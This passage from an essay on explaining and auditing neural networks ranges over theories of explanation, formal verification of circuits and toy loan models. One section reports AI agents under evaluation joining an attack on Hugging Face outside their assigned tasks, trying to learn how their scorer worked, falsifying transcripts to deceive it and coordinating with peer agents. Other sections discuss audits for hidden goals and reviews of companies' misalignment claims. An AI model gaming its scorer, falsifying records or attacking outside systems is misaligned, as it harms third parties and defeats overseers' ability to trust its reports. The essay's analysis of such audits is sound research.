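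The auditor has a problem on either view. The statement "the behaviour depends mainly on the early layers" omits the metric and prompts behind it, so a second analyst can't tell which question to answer. A provider could solve this part of the problem by filing the question along with the answer. Any remaining disagreement would then count against the explanation.

### Auditing the research

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of how a network produced the same behaviour. A third paper later found that both were partly right, and that nobody could compare them directly because their methods differed. Before then, anyone who needed to rely on one of the accounts would have had no good way to choose between them.

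They propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, failed experiments and criticisms, which are now scattered across forums and private messages. Useful habits from the platform would become written guidelines. For activation patching, for example, an auditor would check that the researchers had tried several kinds of corrupted prompt and recorded how much the results changed. The platform would also record the assumptions, experiments and earlier claims that each claim depends on, so that if one experiment failed, everyone could see what else was in doubt.

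Lan and colleagues compare their guidelines with the reporting standards that biologists use for experiments on gene activity. They want the guidelines to be minimal and open to revision, and they warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. They say that nobody should trust an audit system until it has been tested in practice.

One way to test auditors is a blind audit, in which researchers look for a goal that colleagues have hidden in a model. Their findings can then be checked against the known goal. Ordinary networks have no known answer to check against, and analysts who agree can all be wrong. Lan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment on hidden objectives, led by Samuel Marks, as an example of interpretability's practical value.

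The shortcut that the DeepMind team conceded, searching the training documents, is less of a problem for an auditor. If the documents reveal the goal and a second auditor can find the same passages, the audit has worked. But a company may not let auditors see its training documents. The proposed platform has a similar limit, since outsiders can't replicate an experiment on a model whose weights are secret.

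### Why OpenAI's agents joined an attack

Auditors of commercial models therefore depend on the company for access. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing them on cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI first said that the agents wanted to steal the solutions, The Decoder reported. OpenAI then let three outside researchers investigate, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research. They reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the main motive instead seemed to be learning how the automatic scorer worked.

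This explanation is contrastive, and the evidence for it is the kind that Peter Lipton's difference condition requires. Two facts help to separate the two motives. Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks, so they had little need to steal it. They also believed, wrongly, that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the answer in an unintended way, so they needed to know how the scorer worked. Their desire for a passing score doesn't help to separate the motives, because it would be a reason for either.

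The agents' written reasoning supports the same conclusion. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, reports in a summary that learning about the scorer was the most common reason the agents gave. Some wanted solutions to particular tasks, and others wanted login details or computing resources that the group could share. OpenAI's first account was true of some agents but left out the main motive.

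There is some reason to take this chain of thought seriously, even though a chain of thought may not be faithful. The agents tried to falsify the record of their actions to deceive the scorer, but they did not seem interested in disguising their reasoning and often wrote openly about cheating.

The answer changes if one asks instead why the agents joined rather than stayed out. They recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but according to METR, they joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

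A developer who wants to prevent another incident would also ask what in the agents' training made them behave like this. The investigators could not pursue that question because the seven they had agreed on with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. The audited company thus had a say in which why-questions the auditors could ask, and an audit limited in this way can omit the most important question even if it answers all the permitted ones honestly.

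### How far the inquiry depended on OpenAI

METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it about $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the analysis. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the scope and terms of the work. OpenAI limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, down from more than a hundred in METR's private report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted in the published report.

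METR knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. It says this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings.

The investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They mostly used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had accounted for roughly 5% of the activity under investigation. At least 96 of the transcripts contained outputs that the agents had falsified, although the examples METR saw were small and obvious tests.

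Another team might well report different numbers. METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its data were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria and included some other forms of tampering with the scorer. As with Mahale's circuits, the results differ partly because the questions were different.

The explanation of the main motive seems more secure, because it rests on several kinds of evidence. Auditors could test it further by telling the agents that the scorer checks only the final answer, then seeing whether they still try to find out how the scorer works. METR couldn't run this test on the model responsible for most of the activity, because OpenAI had withdrawn it even from its own researchers.

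### Judging a company's evidence

An auditor may also have to judge an argument that a company has already made. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out its case about misalignment in eight numbered claims. Three of them are that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment the company considers more likely.

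Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

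So the second analyst reached the same conclusion but rejected much of the explanation for it. Why the risk was low matters for the next model. A more capable model with the same safeguards might also be safe if good safeguards kept the risk low, but if the risk was low because the current model's capabilities are limited, that reason for confidence no longer applies.

Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk. This is a contrastive objection. Evidence that would look much the same whether the risk was low or high gives little reason to believe that it is low. Suppose an auditor starts out 80% sure that the risk is low, and that a reassuring report has a 90% chance of appearing if the risk is low and a 70% chance if it is high. The report should raise the auditor's confidence only to

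(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 84%.

If a high risk would have produced a reassuring report only 10% of the time, the same report would raise it to about 97%.

METR (2026) had made a similar criticism in May of an earlier Anthropic report, which argued that models automating research posed very little risk of catastrophe. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. In both cases METR judged the argument separately from the conclusion, and much of the value of an outside review comes from doing so.

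The October review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of its report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The internal version contained examples that the public one left out, and these led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An equally competent analyst with only the public report could have reached a more favourable view.

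METR got much more access for its next assessment, which looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep useful information from competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions. A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but says those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

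Readers can't check that judgement against the redacted evidence, so they have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. Even the people who saw the evidence found that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so a regulator with the power to demand documents would at least know what to ask for.

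## What an automated checker asks of an explanation

A machine-checked proof can reduce the need for the kind of trust that readers have to place in METR. Anyone who has a network's weights can run an automated checker on a claim about that network and get the same result. But someone has to state the claim precisely enough for a program to test.

### Whether a program can be an audience

Whoever writes a checker fixes its question before anyone submits an answer. For the invented lender, they might set the refusal as the topic, approval as the contrast, and the values of the inputs as the relevance relation. The checker might accept an answer only if the inputs it cites guarantee a refusal whatever values the other inputs take.

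An explanation doesn't have to use familiar concepts for an automated checker to test it. In Nyrup and Robinson's traffic example, a program could test the rule about scattered pixels as easily as the one about the car park.

Achinstein's theory excludes an automated checker as an audience, because explaining requires an intention to make someone understand, and nobody can sensibly intend that of a program that compares numbers. On his view, a person who submits a claim to a checker is certifying it, and may separately explain the network to people who rely on the verdict. Nyrup and Robinson come closer to including the checker, since they tie understanding to drawing inferences. Given a good account of a network, a checker can infer things that it couldn't otherwise work out in the time available. But it draws only one kind of inference, so it resembles their example of a person who memorised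 a computing textbook and still couldn't keep a computer running.

Van Fraassen's theory fits an automated checker best because it doesn't require anyone to understand the answer. The answer only has to suit the contrast class, the relevance relation and the background knowledge, and the person who writes the checker can write down all three. However, that person still chooses the question, and may choose the wrong one.

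### Sufficient and contrastive sets

One kind of checkable explanation is a set of inputs. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, give the standard definitions. Let f(x) be the network's decision about a case x. A set S of inputs is sufficient if keeping those inputs as they are guarantees the decision:

for every z, f(x on S, z elsewhere) = f(x)

S is contrastive if some change to those inputs alone would alter the decision:

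for some z, f(z on S, x elsewhere) ≠ f(x)

As Canizales and colleagues put it, the first explains why the prediction is what it is, and the second explains how to change it.

Suppose the invented lender adds a third input, and having a guarantor subtracts 4 from the score. The applicant wants a four-year loan and has $1,000 saved but no guarantor, so the score is still 3 and the lender refuses.

| Set | Lowest score if the set stays fixed and the rest vary | Lowest score if only the set varies |
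|---|---|---|
| Loan | −3 | 1 |
| Savings | −3 | 1 |
| Guarantor | −1 | −1 |
| Loan, savings | −1 | −1 |
| Loan, guarantor | 1 | −3 |
| Savings, guarantor | 1 | −3 |

The lender refuses only if the score is above zero. A set is therefore sufficient if the middle column is above zero, and contrastive if the last column is not. The lack of a guarantor forms a sufficient set with either the four-year term or the low savings. Finding a guarantor would reverse the decision by itself, and so would changing both the loan term and the savings, but changing only one of those two would not.

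The last two rows are also contrastive, but each contains an input the applicant doesn't need to change. Researchers usually exclude such sets by requiring an explanation to be minimal. A set is "subset-minimal" if no smaller set inside it is also contrastive, which is true of both the guarantor alone and the pair of loan and savings. A set is "cardinally minimal" if no other contrastive set has fewer members, which is true only of the guarantor.

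### What it costs to find them

Checking six sets by hand is easy, but the number of sets doubles with each extra input. Bassan and colleagues report that finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-hard even for a decision tree, so no known method is guaranteed to find it quickly for large trees. The problem is harder still for a neural network, because even checking a proposed set can be hard. Finding the smallest contrastive set is quick for a decision tree but NP-hard for a neural network.

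A program can provably find a subset-minimal set of inputs that settles the decision with a given average probability across a fixed dataset, and can do so in a reasonable time even for a neural network. The same task for a single case remains NP-hard. A regulator's question about a lender's decisions in general may therefore take much less computation to answer than the applicant's question about one decision.

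In practice, a program lets one more input vary at a time and uses a verifier to check whether the decision could change. The check usually covers only small changes to the inputs, and it has a time limit. Under the usual definition, if the verifier runs out of time on an input, that input goes into the explanation, even though it may not matter.

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, instead label such inputs "unknown" and let them vary in later checks. Their example is a small network with nine inputs, trained on breast cancer data. The usual method gives inputs 6, 7 and 9 as the explanation, but includes 7 and 9 only because the verifier ran out of time. The new method finds that inputs 6, 8 and 9 can help to flip the decision and leaves 7 unknown. Input 8 changes from irrelevant to relevant, although the network and the case are the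 same. Explanations of this kind literally depend on their audience, the verifier, since a faster verifier could produce a different explanation.

On networks with 20 and 100 units, their program was up to 16 times faster than earlier methods. On a network with about 230,000 units, it took an average of 74 minutes per image of a handwritten digit, measured on only three images. Computing explanations under the usual definition took about four hours and did not show that any pixel mattered. The new explanations listed 457 of the 784 pixels on average, and 249 of those were unknown. *FAME* (2026) reports the first explanations of this general kind for a ResNet, a type of image classifier for which exact methods take too long. Its method analyzes an approximation of the network and measures how far the result could be from minimal.

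Canizales and colleagues reduce the computation needed by assuming that restoring an erased concept never moves the model away from its original answer. Under this assumption, a single run of the model is enough to check a set of concepts. They provide evidence for the assumption, but the guarantee holds only where the assumption is true.

### Proofs built from a mechanism

A checker can also test an account of a network's internal components. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny networks, each with one layer and one attention head, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy. The researchers found that the head gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next one down, and copies what it attends to.

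They then proved lower bounds on accuracy. The simplest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million, and uses no explanation. An explanation helps only by making the proof shorter. For example, they showed that a network of this type must be right about a sequence if it is right about certain related sequences with at most three different numbers, so the program needs to check only those. Shorter proofs also use the account of how the head works.

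| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the account of the head as well | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder estimate of errors | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less work than the first and loses less than 5 percentage points. The third reduces the work by only another factor of 16 and loses 25 points.

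The bounds fall because a proof has to cover the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. If several parts of a network each add a small error, the program must calculate the bound as if the errors combine in the most harmful way, unless the explanation shows otherwise. The bound can then drop almost to zero even when the real errors are tiny. Gross and colleagues consider this a key obstacle, and it should get worse in networks with more layers. They also found that, among proofs of similar length, the bounds tended to be tighter for networks that fitted the explanation more closely.

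In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues make the explanation an explicit input to the checker. Their program V takes the network's weights θ and an encoded explanation π, and must satisfy

V(θ, π) ≤ accuracy(θ)

for every π, true or false. A false explanation can therefore produce a useless bound but never an inflated one.

Wu and colleagues applied this to small networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Two earlier papers had given conflicting accounts of such networks. Using their own account, which partly reconciles the two, they proved that 45% of the networks were at least 95% accurate, and did so three times faster than by trying every input. They could not get a useful bound on accuracy from the earlier accounts alone. An auditor faced with rival explanations could use a test like this,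 although failing to find a proof doesn't show that none exists.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using these proofs to grade an explanation's accuracy and simplicity. "Simplicity" here means that a program needs few steps, so a person may still find the explanation very hard to follow.

### Circuits with guarantees

Researchers usually test a circuit on a sample of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, feed the same input to the circuit and the full network, and have a verifier prove that their scores stay within a set distance of each other. The proof covers every input close to the chosen images, not just the images themselves. They compared this with the usual approach on small image classifiers:

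| Images | Sample-tested circuits that meet the guarantee | Time to find a circuit by sampling | Time with a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 0.23 seconds | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 0.31 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 0.11 seconds | 17 minutes |
| Runway views (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes |

The circuits with proofs all met the guarantee and were only slightly larger. But several circuits can pass the same check. In a toy example from the same paper, one component computes the output directly and two others compute it together, and a checker would accept either the single component or the pair as a faithful circuit.

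Verification is much harder for language models. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, verified a circuit of three connections in a model the size of GPT-2 small. The circuit chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark, and was right on all 1,280 prompts in the declared set. To make the proof possible, Somani removed the model's normalisation steps and replaced the attention heads in the circuit with short programs, so the result applies to the rebuilt model, not the original. The contrast class is explicit, since the proof compares only the two quotation marks and holds even if the model scores some other word above both. A similar circuit for closing brackets gave exact results only when it kept all 144 heads.

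Other guarantees are partial in different ways. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends findings about attention from a single input to a limited range of similar inputs. *BlockCert* (2025) applies a machine-checked theorem to the language model TinyLlama, but the theorem relies on error sizes that were measured rather than proved.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, checked whether a sparse autoencoder's features persist when words are replaced with synonyms. In one layer of GPT-2, they could prove that only two or three of the 20 strongest features would. In one example, a paraphrase changed the leading features from ones about growing a pathogen to ones about workplace culture. The autoencoder may not be the only cause, because replacing a single word also changed GPT-2's prediction 21% of the time.

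### A correct proof of the wrong claim

Ladner and Althoff point out that an autoencoder that always reported the same features would pass any stability test, whatever the model was doing. So they also test how closely the autoencoder matches the model. More generally, a checker can confirm that a claim meets its specification, but not that the specification captures what someone wanted to know.

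In Arunkumar V's public-housing case, for example, the family's excess assets were sufficient for a refusal, so a checker for sufficient sets would accept them as the explanation. The family needed a contrastive set, which would have included the home. But even a contrastive set may not help. The smallest one for the invented lender's applicant is the guarantor, which is no use to someone who can't find one. The checker's author could exclude changes that the applicant can't make, but would have to know which changes those are.

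A lender might also prove that changing the religion recorded on an application never changes the decision, even though its network infers religion from addresses.

Somebody therefore has to compare the specification with the question. In *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026), the proof checker Lean checks each proof, and a human expert checks whether the formal statement means the same as the claim in ordinary language.

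The comparison is easier for some ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work with a company called Theorem, and the announcement's authors include Gross and Agrawal from the 2024 study of tiny networks. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 programs that test the libraries. They show that these programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for inputs under 64 MB in a modelled computing environment.

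The researchers could specify in advance that the program must not crash, because hardly anyone wants a crash, whatever they use the program for. But a library that never crashes could still display the wrong picture. For a loan network, even stating the property to check is difficult. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought a lender might be unable to specify aims such as fairness in full, which leaves a checker's author with little to test against.

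## One causal model or many explanations

An automated checker, an engineer and a refused applicant can often all get their answers from the same weights. On one view, there is a single complete explanation and each of them receives part of it. Explanatory pluralists instead hold that one phenomenon can have several correct explanations that do not reduce to a single one.

### The ideal explanatory text

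The philosopher Peter Railton gave the unifying view its best-known form in 1981. He imagined an ideal explanatory text that sets out everything relevant to why an event happened, including the laws involved. Nobody gives such a text in practice, but Railton counted a statement as explanatory to the extent that it reduces our uncertainty about what the text contains. He therefore saw a continuum between explanations and other statements. "Because of your debts" reveals a little of the text behind a refusal, and a full calculation of the score reveals more.

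The audience already has a small role in this definition. As Lloyd and Anderson quote it, the recipient of the statement must know the language and concepts of the text.

David Lewis similarly held that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history. An explanation can mention one cause or a hundred, and the listener's interests determine which causes are worth mentioning.

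For a neural network, the text would be a complete causal model of the computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose something close to this, the "ur-explanation", which is the idealised explanation of a model's behaviour in terms of the internal structures it has learned. They measure explanatory faithfulness against the ur-explanation and argue that each model has only one.

### Whether the text makes a practical difference

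Salmon hoped that Railton's ideal explanatory text would make relevance objective and leave context to determine only which relevant factors to mention. Lloyd and Anderson reply that we can consult the text only through current science. Followers of Railton and of van Fraassen would therefore accept the same questions, give the same explanations and judge them in the same way. Railton conceded that we often can't say how much explanatory information a statement carries, because we don't fully know what the text contains.

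Followers of Railton and van Fraassen still disagree about whether it is worth asking why a particular explanation is correct. Railton's follower can answer that it matches the ideal text, while van Fraassen's rejects the question because an answer would add nothing to the practice of explaining. Lloyd and Anderson conclude that people who want to argue about realism should do so directly, not through theories of explanation.

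Lloyd and Anderson's argument depends on our having no independent access to the text. Neural networks are unusual because anyone with the weights has a complete description of the computation at the lowest level. If an engineer claims that one term lowered a score and the weights show that it didn't, the engineer is wrong whatever theory prevails. The two accounts still agree in practice, because the weights then belong to the background knowledge that van Fraassen's theory uses, but there is less reason to doubt that an objective text exists. At the level of features and circuits, researchers are in the position Lloyd and Anderson describe and have to propose structures and test them.

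### Reasons to want several explanations

Pluralists point out that audiences need different levels of detail. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this, even though they believe in a single ur-explanation. They say the best explanation depends on the concepts people already have and what they want to do. Someone who wants to guarantee a model's safety needs more precision than someone who wants to make a crude change to its behaviour.

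They also warn that a low-level account may not yield a higher-level one. Physicists do not know in general whether the laws of thermodynamics can be derived from those of particle physics. Likewise, an account of attention heads might not answer a question about a chatbot's personality.

Audiences also have different concepts. *TED* (2018), an early proposal for teaching AI systems to explain their decisions, concludes that it seems impossible to produce one meaningful explanation without knowing anything about its audience.

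A follower of Railton can accept all of this by treating the different explanations as parts of one text, put in different words. Facts outside the network are harder to accommodate. A language model, for example, only assigns probabilities to possible next words, and other software chooses among them, often at random. If that software picked the second most probable word, a complete account of the network would explain the probabilities but not why the software chose that word.

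### A loan model with three inputs

A simple scoring rule shows how far one causal model can go. Suppose that another invented lender uses

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt − postcode flag

and approves anyone who scores zero or above. Income and debt are in units of $50,000, and the flag is 1 for certain postcodes and 0 for the rest. An applicant who earns $50,000, owes $40,000 and lives in an unflagged postcode scores

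2 × 1 − 3 × 0.8 − 0 = −0.4

and the lender refuses.

The engineer wants to know which term is responsible. The refused applicant is 0.9 behind an applicant who has the same income and postcode but owes only $25,000, and so scores 0.5. The debt term accounts for the whole gap, since 3 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.9.

The applicant wants to know what income would have been enough. With the same debt and postcode, the score reaches zero when 2 × income = 2.4, so the income would have to be 1.2, or $60,000. Reducing the debt to about $33,300 would also have worked.

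Someone submits to an automated checker the claim that the score always rises with income. If two applicants differ only in income, their scores differ by twice the difference in income, so the claim holds for every applicant and the checker accepts it.

All three answers follow from one equation and none conflicts with the others, so the unifying view works very well up to this point.

But a regulator might ask whether the postcode flag stands in for a protected group. Suppose the lender uses this rule in two towns, and half of the applicants in each live in flagged postcodes. In the first town, members of a religious minority make up 80% of the applicants from flagged postcodes and 20% of the others. In the second town, they make up 50% of both. The flag then lowers scores by the following amounts on average:

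| | Minority applicants | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| First town | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Second town | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The equation is the same in both towns, so nobody could discover this difference by studying it.

The regulator might also ask why the lender adopted the flag. Perhaps borrowers in those postcodes had often failed to repay, or a manager wanted to avoid lending to the minority. The flag lowers an applicant's score by one point in either case.

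Railton's follower can reply that the ideal text was always meant to extend beyond the computer. Railton thought that different sciences fill in different parts of the same text, so it could include the manager's motives and the population of each town. This is a good defence of Railton, but it gives up the idea that a complete causal model of the computation would serve every audience. Nobody has this larger text, and how much of it an investigator should try to fill in depends on the question asked. Even a complete version would not settle whether the lender was justified in using the flag, which is partly a legal question.

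### Many explanations of one tiny network

The equation is easy to read because its terms already have names. In a trained network, researchers have to find the parts and decide what they do, and several answers may pass the same tests.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for every explanation of a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network computed "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and had two hidden layers of three units each. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 gave the right answer every time.

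They then tried to read each unit in these circuits as a logic gate. One unit can allow several readings. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are on. If we count only 0 as "off", the unit computes "or". If we count both 0 and 1 as "off", it computes "and". The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

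The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for "exclusive or" and using the interchange interventions associated with causal abstraction to look for places in the network that could implement each one. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network:

| | Two units per layer | Five units per layer |
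|---|---|---|
| Median number of circuit interpretations | 38 | 910,000 |
| Median number of matches to an algorithm | 8 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

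These results do not directly support pluralism. Pluralists usually say that different explanations are compatible because they serve different purposes, whereas Méloux and colleagues fixed the purpose and the method to find explanations that conflict. The results show most clearly that the usual tests are too weak to select one explanation. A circuit may perform the task by itself even if the intact network does not rely on it. Adding requirements is also difficult. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that anyone can turn a faithful circuit into a different one by adding a variable that does nothing. Requiring the smallest possible circuit would exclude this, but finding that circuit is computationally intractable.

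Some of the conflicts may also be less serious than they seem. In the example of the unit with three activation levels, "or" and "and" are both true summaries of the same number, and a full description includes both. A unifier could say that the network has one complete causal model and many simplified versions of it. Which simplification is better depends partly on what the later units do with the number.

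Stricter tests might still leave several explanations. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring sparse circuits did not single one out. They compare the situation with classical mechanics, where two formulations posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Citing van Fraassen and Achinstein, they also consider the pragmatic view that an explanation need not be unique as long as it lets people predict or control the network, a view that would satisfy many engineers but not an auditor.

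### Different circuits for one computation

Bayat Makou and colleagues used sequence copying to test directly whether different circuits mean different computations. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five words again, and the correct answer was the target. The words came from four frequency bands and a mixed control group. The researchers searched for a circuit three times per condition in each of five models, which produced 75 circuits.

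In the largest model, pairs of circuits found with words of different frequencies shared an average of 36.6% of the connections that appeared in either circuit. Circuits from repeated searches with words of the same frequency shared only 38.5%, so most of the difference had little to do with word frequency.

Several tests suggested that the computation was the same. Connections found using only one group of words helped 81% to 97% as much with the other groups as with that group. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. When the researchers copied internal states between prompts with rare and common words, the output in these four models followed the copied state at least 94% of the time. Whether the two prompts used words of the same frequency made almost no difference.

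Tests like these could miss a real difference, so the researchers built a case where they knew there was one. They trained small networks to follow one of two rules, either copying from the prompt or using a memorised table, depending on the prompt's first word. Separate experiments confirmed that the rules relied on different components in six networks. In those six, circuits for the two rules shared 21% of their connections, compared with 79% for repeated searches on the same rule. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

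This evidence favours the unifying view, since the many circuits look like partial descriptions of one computation. However, the evidence comes from a single family of models and two simple tasks. The researchers looked only at connections between components, so they could have missed differences inside a component. They also can't say whether the models contain several independent routes to the answer or whether the search selects different parts of one route. Either way, a complete causal model would include all the routes. Their result may not extend to Mahale's circuits, which did not succeed and fail on the same sentences.

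*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) studied 30 small, separately trained networks that all tracked perfectly whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. It measured how many units were needed to carry this information, meaning that replacing those units' activations changed the answer as expected more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. A lender who retrains a network therefore can't assume that the old explanation still applies, though the result isn't evidence that a single network has several explanations.

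### One theory that answers many questions

Some researchers accept that audiences need different answers but want them to come from a common source. In *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues propose building a scientific theory of a model and deriving explanations from it. They take the idea from van Fraassen's broader philosophy of science and argue that work applying his account of why-questions to AI has neglected it. The theory must match every observed output, predict new ones well enough, and be open to revision when it fails.

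Their program, CoBoT, represents the theory as a set of boxes. Each box gives a range for each input that an attribution method has marked as important, and the resulting decision. For the three-input lender, one box might cover unflagged applicants who earn $40,000 to $50,000, owe $40,000 to $50,000 and are refused. Another might cover those who earn $60,000 to $75,000, owe $25,000 to $40,000 and are approved. The refused applicant could look for the nearest approval box, while a regulator could examine all the refusal boxes.

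Suppose the attribution method overlooks the postcode flag. Someone from a flagged postcode who earns $65,000 and owes $35,000 falls into the second box but scores −0.5, so the lender refuses. CoBoT would break up that box and build new ones that fit all the cases seen so far. Its predictions for the applicants seen so far would then be correct, but it would still be using the wrong inputs.

The theory suits questions about inputs and decisions, but it offers less to an engineer who wants to know about internal components, because it treats the model as a black box. The audience also matters later, when two theories fit the observations equally well. Müller and colleagues say it is then rational to choose the more useful one, and an applicant and a regulator may choose differently.

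### One set of concepts for everyone

Another approach is to build the model so that everyone can use the same concepts. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a language model trained with a library of more than 33,000 concepts. They want any user to be able to ask which parts of the input mattered, which ideas were responsible for the output, and which training texts resemble it. They do not claim that the similar texts caused the output.

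To answer the question about ideas, they break the score of each possible output word into contributions:

score = sum of the concepts' contributions + residual

The residual is the part the concepts don't account for. For example, a word's score of 6 might consist of 3.5 from "credit decisions", 1.5 from "formal tone" and a residual of 1. Removing "formal tone" should then lower the score by 1.5, no matter who asks for the explanation. A different training run would produce different weights but use the same concept library and kind of breakdown, which should make explanations easier to compare.

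Steerling-8B's average score on standard benchmarks was within about 10% of the average for similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. So this design does not seem to make a model useless for ordinary work.

The shared concepts have limits, most of which Madsen and colleagues acknowledge. A concept may contain more than its label suggests, as when "sports" also carries information about gender. The concept's contribution to the score would still be correct, but a regulator looking for discrimination could easily miss the gender information. The concept layer also comes near the end of the network, so the breakdown shows how concepts led to the output but not how the network formed them. The researchers say they are not claiming to make the whole model understandable.

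*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) sets a stricter standard. It requires every concept to mean the same thing to the user as it does in the model, and the concepts to determine the output. Steerling-8B does not fully meet the second requirement because its output also depends on the residual. If an audience needs a concept that the library lacks, someone will have to add it or express it using existing concepts.

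### Translating between audiences

Whether there is one explanation or several, somebody usually has to restate a technical finding for people who could not use the original. The words and the amount of detail can change. The three-input lender shows what can go wrong:

| True statement | Careless translation | Why the translation is false |
|---|---|---|
| An income of 1.2 would have been enough for this applicant | Anyone who earns $60,000 is approved | With the same debt and a flagged postcode, the score is −1 |
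| The score always rises with income | Any pay rise will get you the loan | An income of 1.1 gives this applicant a score of −0.2 |
| The flag did not lower this applicant's score | The lender ignores postcodes | A flagged applicant loses one point |

The first translation omits the conditions under which the statement was true. The second answers a different question because it replaces "higher rather than lower" with "approved rather than refused". The third presents a fact about one person as a fact about the rule.

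A translation should therefore keep the topic, the contrast and any conditions, and give people correct expectations about what would happen if something changed. Madsen and colleagues require their attributions to predict the effect of a change to within a set tolerance. One could test a translation similarly by asking applicants who have read the letter whether a given change would get them approved, then running the model with that change and comparing the results.

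Concepts need particular care because people may not notice that they disagree about them. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) gives the example of "matrix", which may mean a table of data to an engineer and the surroundings of a cell to a biologist. "Income" could cause the same problem if the lender means a household's earnings before tax and the applicant thinks of take-home pay.

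An explanation reworded for a different audience also has to preserve the original's uncertainty. The Mary and John circuit preserved 87% of Mary's lead, so calling it "the reason" for the model's answer overstates the experiment's result. Rewording also can't supply information that the original lacks. An engineer who has to tell the regulator whether the postcode flag is a proxy for religion will need figures on who lives in those postcodes.
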